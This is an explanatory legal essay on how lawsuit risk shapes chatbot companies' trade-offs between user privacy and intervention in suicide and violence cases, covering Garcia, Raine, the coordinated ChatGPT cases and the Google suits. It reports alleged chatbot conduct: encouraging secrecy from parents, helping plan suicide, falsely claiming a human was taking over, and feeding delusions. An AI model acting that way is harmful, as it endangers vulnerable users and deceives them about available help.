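# How the risk of being sued shapes AI companies' choices between user privacy and intervention

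## Negligence, product liability and how chatbot providers monitor users

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, can read what their users write. Most of it is schoolwork, computer code and everyday questions, but some users write about killing themselves, and a few write about killing other people. A company that notices such a conversation rarely knows whether the writer is planning to act, venting or drafting a crime novel, but it still has to decide how to respond. If it does too little, someone may die and the family may sue. It may also overreact and send police to the home of someone who only confided a dark thought.

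In the United States, much of the legal pressure on this choice comes from tort law, which lets an injured person claim damages for a civil wrong other than breach of contract. The company's options, from the least intrusive to the most, are roughly these:

1. let the chatbot answer and do nothing more;
2. have the chatbot refuse to help, or show a helpline number;
3. pass the conversation to an employee, who reads it;
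4. suspend or ban the account;
5. alert a parent, or a contact whom the user has chosen;
6. report the user to the police on the company's own initiative (a referral).

A ban is hard to place in this order because it reveals nothing to outsiders but also does little for a potential victim, since the user can still act and the company no longer sees what the user writes. Alerts and referrals both send information outside the company. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that an alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into evidence.

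### How OpenAI monitors conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) is the company's own account of how it monitors users. Software first scans users' content and behavior with tools that include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation of OpenAI's rules or escalate the case for closer study. If a violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the account and any others the same person holds. Users can appeal.

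Staff investigate a limited number of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health experts on the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For users who may harm themselves, ChatGPT shows local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, urges them to seek emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversation, but in rare cases they may be told that reviewers have seen signs of acute distress. In April OpenAI was still planning a similar "trusted contact" feature for adults. It began the rollout on May 7, as the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) notes in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*.

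A user writes to a chatbot to get an answer. Software then searches the text for danger, an employee reads it to decide whether to disclose it, and the police may use it to prevent a crime or to prosecute one. Cheon and colleagues argue that each of these uses needs its own justification, so a sound reason for warning the police does not automatically justify using the same words at trial.

OpenAI was monitoring users before the April statement. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), published that October, described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review. OpenAI expanded its options for notifying outsiders during a run of lawsuits and official inquiries. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls that fall. In February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had suspended eight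 months earlier killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, the month of the statement. This sequence is consistent with litigation driving the changes, but it is equally consistent with bad press or the fear of prosecution driving them.

### Negligence and the absence of a duty to rescue

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm. A judge decides whether there was a duty, so a company that owed none can end the suit before a jury hears evidence about whether it was careless.

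The California Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) helps show when a duty exists. Three athletes, whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers, sued two sports bodies for failing to protect them. The court said that people must by default take reasonable care in their own activities, but that a person who has not created a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it. Someone who sees a stranger drowning may legally walk on. The court accepted that this rule can look morally questionable, but kept it because people should be free to choose whether to help, and because there is no workable standard for a case in which fifty bystanders all failed to act.

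A failure to act can be part of causing harm, rather than just a failure to prevent it. A driver who fails to brake has omitted something, but the driving created the risk. Under *Brown*, a court has to look at the defendant's conduct as a whole and decide whether it created or increased the danger. Much of the argument over chatbots is about this question. A company that merely stores a threatening message resembles the passer-by at the river, but the comparison fails if its chatbot answered the message and made the user more determined or better prepared.

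One federal judge has accepted the second description, at least provisionally. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk they could control. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the allegations remain untested at trial.

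### Special relationships and negligent undertaking

Even a defendant who did not create a danger may have to act. One ground is a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. A relationship qualifies if it gives the victim a right to expect protection, as with a school and its pupils or an innkeeper and guests, or if it lets the defendant control the dangerous person. In the taekwondo case, the intermediate appeals court found a special relationship between the coach and USA Taekwondo, which had registered him and could bar him from coaching. It found no such relationship between the coach and the US Olympic Committee, which could only regulate USA Taekwondo. The California Supreme Court approved the intermediate court's method without ruling on those two findings.

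Courts have also found a special relationship between therapists and patients, most famously in *Tarasoff* (1976), and *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) argues for a comparable duty on AI firms. The analogy with the banned coach is weaker than it looks, because barring a coach takes away his access to athletes, while closing a ChatGPT account leaves the user with the same weapons and the same grudge. Plaintiffs in suicide cases also face an unfavorable precedent. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued church counselors who were not therapists over their child's suicide, and the California Supreme Court found no duty to prevent the death. A chatbot that listens for months without being a therapist looks rather like those counselors. Plaintiffs can reply that courts typically look for a vulnerable, dependent person and a defendant with some control over that person's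 welfare, and that companion apps cultivate this dependence.

The other main ground is negligent undertaking: someone who volunteers to protect people may be liable for doing it carelessly. The usual statement of the rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. In the California Supreme Court's *Paz v. State of California* (2000), the judges broke it into five elements:

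1. the defendant undertook to perform a service for someone;
2. the defendant should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect third persons;
3. the defendant performed it without reasonable care;
4. physical harm to a third person resulted;
5. the carelessness increased the risk, or the defendant had taken over a duty owed to the third person, or somebody relied on the service and suffered harm as a result.

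The fifth element defeats many claims. Francisco Paz crashed his motorcycle at an intersection where a developer was late installing traffic lights. The court held that the developer had left the existing danger unchanged, and that failing to reduce a risk is not the same as increasing it.

The closest parallel to chat monitoring is a case about security cameras at a shopping mall. In *The Irvine Company LLC v. The Superior Court of Orange County* (California Court of Appeal, 2023), a very drunk visitor turned cartwheels in a parking structure, sat on its outer wall and fell several stories. The mall had hired a firm to watch its cameras and stop horseplay. That evening, a new, partly trained employee was watching the cameras alone while a more experienced colleague was in the break room, and no guard intervened. The court ruled for the mall's owner, reasoning that hiring guards had, if anything,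 lowered the visitor's risk and that she had not relied on them.

Under the mall court's reasoning, a provider that scans chats and misses a warning does not become liable just because it was scanning. Without that protection, companies might conclude that it is safer not to look. But the protection has limits. A parent who has signed up for distress alerts may stop checking a child's phone in reliance on them. The newcomer at the mall's console never recognized the danger, whereas an OpenAI reviewer may have read a threat and decided against reporting it, which makes the harm easier to foresee. Chatbots also talk to their users, which the mall's cameras did not do.

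Some companies may still prefer not to know what users say in their chats. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes judging a system's design by why the developer chose it. A design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits what care requires, but one chosen to avoid knowing evades the duty. The proposal concerns fiduciary duty, which is stricter than ordinary negligence, and applying it would require proving motive, even though a company that encrypts its chats could have both motives.

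### The factors California courts weigh

A special relationship does not settle the matter in California. Judges then consult the factors from the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who cut his hand on a cracked faucet handle that his host had known about. The factors are:

- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
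- how closely the defendant's conduct connects to the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether a duty would help to prevent future harm;
- how heavily a duty would burden the defendant, and what it would do to the community;
- whether insurance for the risk is available and common, and what it costs.

In *Brown*, the court rejected the athletes' argument that these factors could create a duty by themselves, without the required relationship. The factors can only limit an existing duty or excuse a whole category of defendants from it.

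The community factor matters most for user privacy, and *Brown* illustrates it with *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), in which a bystander to a gang shooting in a mobile home park sued his landlord for renting to gang members. Although landlords have a special relationship with their tenants, the court declined to make them turn away people they believed to be in gangs, because landlords would end up judging applicants by race, dress or family, and the screening probably would not stop shootings. A provider could make the same argument against a broad duty to report worrying chats. Its filters would produce false positives, and users who are not dangerous would be harmed by being flagged or reported. The strength of this argument depends on the error rate and on what happens after a mistaken flag, since a second look by a reviewer does much less harm than a visit from armed police.

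### How much care: the Hand formula

Where there is a duty, somebody must still decide how much care was enough. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea in algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

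B < P × L.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a provider's software flags 1 million conversations a year. Having employees read them costs $5 per conversation, so B is $5 million. Without this review, there is a 50% chance each year of an attack that the review would have prevented, and such an attack would cause a $20 million loss, so P × L is $10 million. Because B is less than P × L, the provider is negligent if it does not review the conversations.

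Nearly all of the flagged conversations come from harmless people, who would rather that no stranger read them. If that loss of privacy is worth $8 per conversation, B rises from $5 million to $13 million, and the formula no longer requires review. The same is true for any loss above $5 per conversation, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the loss.

Hand counted more than the owner's money in B. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he weighed the attendant's freedom to go ashore against constant watching. A court could treat users' privacy in the same way. But the plaintiffs are a bereaved family with a specific death to describe, and the million people whose chats an employee would read are not parties to the case. A company that considers only its own costs will compare the $5 million with the damages it expects to pay, and will count privacy only so far as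 users leave or sue. Liability can therefore push a company toward more monitoring than its users would choose. The opposite error can occur when a company owes no duty, because it pays none of the $10 million and may skip a review that most users would gladly accept.

### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a defective product caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. The plaintiff can claim that the product was unsafe as designed, even if the company built it exactly to plan (a design defect), or that the company did not tell users about the product's dangers (a failure to warn). In practice, strict liability is closer to negligence than its definition suggests, since many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative, much as Hand did.

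Product liability applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a product. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) reports that Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem wants to build on this approach for AI companions and treat harmful algorithms as design defects.

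Plaintiffs now plead negligence and product liability together. On May 10, 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Florida's attorney general combined the same claims with others in a civil suit on June 1. One of Joshi's allegations, in Rinkerman's summary, is that OpenAI failed to create a product that would alert a human when the police might need to investigate. If courts accept that as a design defect, the rule that no one has to rescue a drowning stranger may give OpenAI little help. The allegation also matters for privacy, because fixing the alleged defect would require reading more of users' chats. A company can answer many other design claims by changing how the chatbot replies, and most warning claims by printing a warning.

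### Section 230 and the Stored Communications Act

Section 230, a federal law enacted in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what others post. It is unclear whether it protects chatbot providers, because their own models generate the replies. By October 2025, no court had decided whether the law covers AI-generated content, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

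The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars covered providers from disclosing the contents of users' communications unless an exception applies, and the police generally need a warrant to get them. The emergency exception, in section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, allows a provider to disclose them to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone may die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency calls for disclosure "without delay". An earlier version required "immediate danger". A commentary on FindLaw criticized the bill that loosened the wording because it would allow more frequent disclosures with no court oversight and no notice to subscribers.

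The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a provider complies with the Act whether it stays silent or discloses in good faith. That leaves the decision to the company, subject to any duty tort law imposes. Companies do use this discretion when officials request data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 emergency requests from July to December 2025 and disclosure in one of them, although some of the other nine may have failed the legal test or concerned accounts with no relevant data. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. These figures exclude referrals, which the company initiates.

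The emergency exception also covers only disclosures to governmental entities. A provider that wanted to send a teenager's actual words to a parent would need another exception, such as consent, so it is legally simpler to send only a notice that something seems wrong. All of this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people, and Cheon and colleagues leave open whether it covers conversations with a machine. If it does not, neither its confidentiality rule nor its exceptions apply, and users would have to rely on other privacy laws and the company's own promises.

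## Suicide lawsuits against Character.AI, OpenAI and Google

An AI company that learns a user may be suicidal is often legally allowed to tell someone. Since October 2024, bereaved families have been asking American courts to rule that companies are sometimes required to do so. The first suit was mostly about what a chatbot wrote to a teenager. Later suits rely heavily on what the company's own software had detected, which makes its monitoring part of the case against it.

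### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to several of them before he died by suicide in February 2024, at 14. On October 22, 2024, she sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had invested in the company. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer protection statute.

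On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway granted the motion to dismiss for the emotional distress claim but let most of the rest of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She found a duty under Florida law, which imposes one when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Garcia therefore did not have to prove a special relationship or show that anyone at the company had read Sewell's messages.

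The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. Courts had repeatedly rejected suits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides, and the company argued that a chatbot's replies deserve the same protection, partly because users have a right to receive them. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's replies count as speech, the Daily Journal reported. She did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling therefore postponed the question, although many headlines described it as settled.

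Lawyers and scholars still disagree about whether free-speech protections should shield AI companies from these lawsuits. One commentator in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argued that people should be able to create works without fearing a jury verdict over harmful behavior by a tiny fraction of the audience. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that even if chatbot output is speech, the Constitution does not automatically protect it. She noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

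This dispute affects how much companies monitor users, because Conway's product ruling covers defects in the app but not the ideas it expresses. A plaintiff who sues over what the chatbot said therefore risks losing on free speech grounds. It is safer to sue over the lack of an age check, the app's failure to end a conversation or its failure to alert parents. Fixing any of these defects would require a company to find out more about its users.

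Garcia and families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas settled in January 2026 on private terms. Conway's order remains the best-known ruling on chatbot liability, but it is one trial judge's reading of Florida law at an early stage of the case, and no other court has to follow it.

### What Character.AI changed for minors

Character.AI announced new protections in the same week that Garcia sued. They included changes to the model for minors, a notice after an hour of continuous use and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. Two Texas families sued on December 9, 2024, and three days later the company described a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what anyone had written.

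The largest change came on October 29, 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day and began building tools to estimate users' ages. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention lawsuits. A company that is being sued has good reason not to credit its opponents, so the omission does not show that the lawsuits played no part.

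This remedy avoids much of the conflict between privacy and intervention. If children can't confide in a company's characters, the company doesn't have to read their confessions or alert their parents. But it must work out who is a child, and it takes the product away from every teenager who used it harmlessly or found it comforting. Character.AI could accept these drawbacks because it sells entertainment. OpenAI would find it much harder to exclude minors from a product that many of them use for homework.

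### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26 (*Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. They claim defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue for unfair competition and wrongful death, and bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

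The allegations about monitoring are unusually precise. OpenAI's moderation software, the parents say, scored every message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm, violence or sexual content. Of Adam's messages:

- 377 received a flag for self-harm;
- 181 of these scored above 50% confidence;
- 23 scored above 90%.

The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week in April 2025. By March Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, whose memory feature had stored his age. The parents allege that no safety feature ended a conversation, notified them or passed their son to a person in response.

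ChatGPT refuses when a user asks for the full text of a copyrighted book. The parents argue that OpenAI had therefore built a way to stop a conversation and chose not to use it for conversations about suicide.

The Raines do not explain how they obtained the scores before OpenAI had to hand over any internal records. They had Adam's devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so their lawyers may have run the messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's software could detect, but not what it detected at the time. The complaint is unclear on this point. It describes the scoring as happening in real time, but it also says that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs.

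Software that judges one message at a time can miss a crisis that is obvious from the user's history. According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A reviewer who knew the preceding months would have understood it at once. The parents also note that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on one of OpenAI's self-harm tests when the tester asked a single question, but 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. Judging the whole history would be more accurate, but the company would have to keep and connect months of a user's most private statements.

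In addition to damages, the parents want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, undergo quarterly audits and notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want OpenAI to delete models and data built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards. The complaint therefore asks OpenAI to monitor minors' conversations more closely while keeping less data from them.

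### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing (Fortune, 2025). In its formal answer on November 25, 2025, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

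The figure of 100 is OpenAI's most effective point with the public because it rebuts the charge that the chatbot only encouraged him. It may also be the company's most awkward point in court, because a system that sends a user to a crisis line 100 times has, in some sense, detected danger 100 times. The Raines can accept the number and ask why the chatbot responded to the hundredth sign the same way it responded to the first.

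The complaint partly supports OpenAI on causation, since it includes a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But under California law, a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in a death, not the sole cause, and a vulnerable person can be pushed further. It is harder for the parents to show what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently, because an alert helps only if somebody receives it in time and acts on it well. The Raines have a strong answer, because they allege that Adam wanted his family to notice. He told ChatGPT that he had tried to show his mother an injury, and later that he wanted someone to find the evidence of his plans and stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

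The argument from the terms of use looks weaker. In product cases, courts usually ask whether the misuse was foreseeable, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some talked to it about suicide. Minors can also back out of many contracts, and the parents are suing partly for their own loss.

The suit has also exposed Adam's private conversations. OpenAI filed his transcripts under seal. In a statement on how it handles such cases, updated on December 17, OpenAI (2025) reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision. OpenAI's argument for confidentiality and the parents' wish to make more of his words public also suited their respective cases.

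### Proceeding No. 5431

Seven more suits against OpenAI were filed in California in early November 2025. Several were over the suicides of adults, and others were brought by living users who said ChatGPT had fed their delusions. The plaintiffs asked for the suits to be handled together, and Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026). The cases include *Raine* and a suit by First County Bank over a killing, which raises the issue of harm to third parties.

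OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but delay may have been one. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over, and barred new motions about evidence or the adequacy of the complaints. The Raines had filed more than two months before the others and lost much of that lead.

Coordination lets one judge decide questions that twelve judges might have answered differently, including whether ChatGPT is a product. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims may fail while the negligence claims survive. Coordination also increases the risk to OpenAI, which could settle with one family cheaply, because a ruling that it must act on what its own systems flag would affect every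 case in the group.

The San Francisco proceeding has moved slowly. On August 4, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. On October 14, private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco, and eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The lawyers expect the private suits to join the proceeding. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

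Two of the coordinated cases concern what ChatGPT allegedly told users about its own monitoring. The family of Joshua Enneking, 26, alleges that he asked ChatGPT what would lead it to report him to the police, and that it answered, in substance, that an imminent plan with specifics would. The family says he then described such a plan and nobody came. The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT told him a human was taking over the conversation when it could not arrange that. These claims fit negligent undertaking better than *Raine* does, since a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

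One of the October suits shows how hard some conversations would be for scanning software to detect. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after months of philosophical conversations persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Software that looks for explicit statements about self-harm might miss much of this, and software sensitive enough to catch it would also flag many harmless conversations about philosophy.

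### The suits against Google

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old in Florida who had used its chatbot, Gemini, and took his own life in October 2025. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into a delusion that it was his wife and sent him on missions that could have killed other people. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks, but nobody at the company intervened. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. OpenAI gave a similar answer in *Raine*.

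The two cases cannot be reliably ranked by their number of flags, because each company decides what its software looks for and how strong a match must be to trigger a flag. A strict threshold can produce 38 flags from the same conversations in which a loose one produces several hundred. A large total may therefore mean that the company was trying harder to find people in trouble.

A second suit against Google concerns a child who is alive. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a 13-year-old who found Gemini through Google search on a school-issued Chromebook in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. Her lawyers, who sued on November 4, 2026, allege that Gemini gave her several psychiatric diagnoses, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, all without alerting her school or parents. They also invoke California's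 new companion-chatbot statute. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported that the case is now in federal court.

The right person to alert differs in each of these cases. Adam Raine had parents at home. Emma had parents and a school, but alerting the school would have involved teachers in a matter her family might have preferred to keep private. Jonathan Gavalas was an adult who believed a chatbot was his wife, so he may not have named anyone for Google to call.

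### From a flag to proof of knowledge

In *Garcia*, the plaintiff argued that anyone building such an app should have expected some children to come to harm, which is a claim about users in general. Where a company's system flagged a user's messages, later plaintiffs can argue that the company knew that particular user was at risk. The parents in *Raine* use such flags for several legal purposes.

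The plaintiffs say the flags prove the company had "actual knowledge", and so had something specific to warn about. They also argue that the flags show a safer design was practical, since a program that can detect a crisis could also have triggered a response. And they argue that the company showed conscious disregard for safety by continuing the conversations after so many flags. Under California law, such disregard can support punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the family's compensation.

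OpenAI can argue that a score in a database is not knowledge in the ordinary sense, and that if no employee saw the 377 flags, no one at the company knew Adam was in danger. This argument has some merit, especially against punitive damages, which for a corporation depend on the state of mind of its senior people. But it is an awkward defense for a company that advertises its monitoring, and it raises the question of why no one looked at the flags.

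Plaintiffs could use any flag that got no response as evidence, so a company could reduce its legal exposure by flagging less or by deleting the scores soon after the software produces them. Product liability limits the benefit of that strategy. As the Raines plead it, the duty to warn covers dangers that were "known or knowable", so a company cannot avoid liability by declining to learn that its product harms some teenagers. Still, if the company never looked for a crisis in a teenager's chats, no plaintiff could show that it had found one and ignored it.

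Companies that keep monitoring face the opposite pressure, to act on every flag whether or not the action helps. Showing a helpline number for the hundredth time takes almost no effort and creates a record the company can use in its defense. Alerting a parent takes more effort and may do more good, but it can also lead to a lawsuit if the alert goes to an abusive home.

### When OpenAI changed its policies

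The table sets changes at the two companies that the families sued first beside the events around them.

| Date | Suits, press and government | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; national press coverage | Character.AI adds a suicide-line pop-up and protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue; *The New York Times* reports Adam's death | OpenAI publishes its statement on self-harm and the police |
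| September 2, 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls with distress alerts |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies | |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | Altman ranks teen safety above privacy; OpenAI announces age prediction |
| September 29, 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 29, 2025 | Regulators and reporters are questioning Character.AI | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors |
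| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January 2026 | Garcia settles | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction |
| May 7, 2026 | No. 5431 is under way | OpenAI begins rolling out trusted contacts |

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but was speaking sooner because of recent heartbreaking cases. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is close to what the Raines alleged. It promised parental controls and said it was exploring emergency contacts. It also said it might refer threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

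Three weeks later, OpenAI had changed that position for minors. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, posted hours before the Senate hearing, Altman wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. He argued that adults' conversations with an AI deserve protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for serious dangers.

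OpenAI promised parental controls before the Federal Trade Commission sent its demands, so the demands cannot have prompted the promise. The suit and the newspaper story appeared on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. Altman's willingness to involve the police came after the suit, the commission's demands and the announcement of the hearing, and any of them may have contributed. OpenAI had also been working on mental health safeguards before August, so the suit may have changed when it planned to release them more than what it planned to do.

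OpenAI's treatment of suicidal adults is a rough test of how much liability alone can change a company's behavior. Most of the people whose deaths are at issue in the coordinated proceeding were adults. Yet after a dozen lawsuits, OpenAI's April 2026 account of its monitoring still described police referrals only for threats to others. For suicidal adults, the company added a contact whom the user picks in advance. Not sending police may be wise, since their visits to people in mental health crises sometimes end in injury or death, and a company that sends them could be sued for that too.

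OpenAI's distress alerts work only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. Either of them can end the link, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. OpenAI acknowledged when it launched the alerts that some would be false alarms, and said this was better than staying silent. To protect teenagers, OpenAI also profiles all its users to predict which of them are under 18, using signals such as the age of the account and the hours the person is active. Adults wrongly classed as minors can restore full access by submitting a selfie for an age check.

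### How many users, and whether alerts help

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had a conversation with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and that small changes in the definition could change the estimates considerably.

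Companies automate most of their response because so many people are involved. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of those 1.2 million people, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time employees. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a company of OpenAI's size. The loss of privacy may be the larger obstacle, because strangers would read what more than a million people wrote at their worst moments every week.

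Very few users who talk about suicide with a chatbot would die by suicide without intervention. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed models built mostly from medical records. For most of the models, no more than about 1% of the people classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide. Chat messages may be more revealing than medical records, but a company that alerts a family whenever its software finds suicidal talk should still expect nearly all of its alerts to concern someone who would have survived. The alerts can still be useful, because a teenager who would survive may badly need a parent's help.

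There is little direct evidence on whether chatbot alerts save lives. The closest comparison is software that schools use to scan students' schoolwork and messages. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), Lynsay Ayer and colleagues interviewed school staff and others, who gave examples of students whom nobody would otherwise have identified as at risk. The researchers found few studies of how accurate the programs were or whether they reduced suicide. They also heard worries about privacy and about schools without enough counselors to respond.

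There is better evidence that the prospect of disclosure makes teenagers less willing to seek care. *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (Carol Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomized experiment in which 562 high school students each listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor either promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Among students who heard either promise, 67% said they would be willing to seek care from that doctor in future, compared with 53% of those who heard none. The figure was 72% for complete confidentiality and 62% for confidentiality with exceptions.

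A ten-point gap is meaningful but not enormous, and it measures what students said they would do after hearing a recording. A teenager who stops confiding in a doctor loses a source of care, while one who stops confiding in ChatGPT may turn to a friend, to nobody, or to a chatbot from a company that sends no alerts. The alert system has clearly helped only if the teenager turns to a friend. The effect probably also depends on the family. If the Raines' son wanted his mother to notice, as they say he did, an alert would have told her what he was struggling to tell her himself. But for a teenager whose despair is about a parent, alerts could take away the one place where it felt safe to talk about it.

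## Tarasoff and the therapist's duty to protect others

Psychotherapists faced the conflict between keeping a patient's secrets and warning a potential victim half a century before chatbot companies faced a similar one. Patients speak freely because they expect secrecy, and a few talk about killing someone. The leading American case on what a therapist must then do is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

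### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

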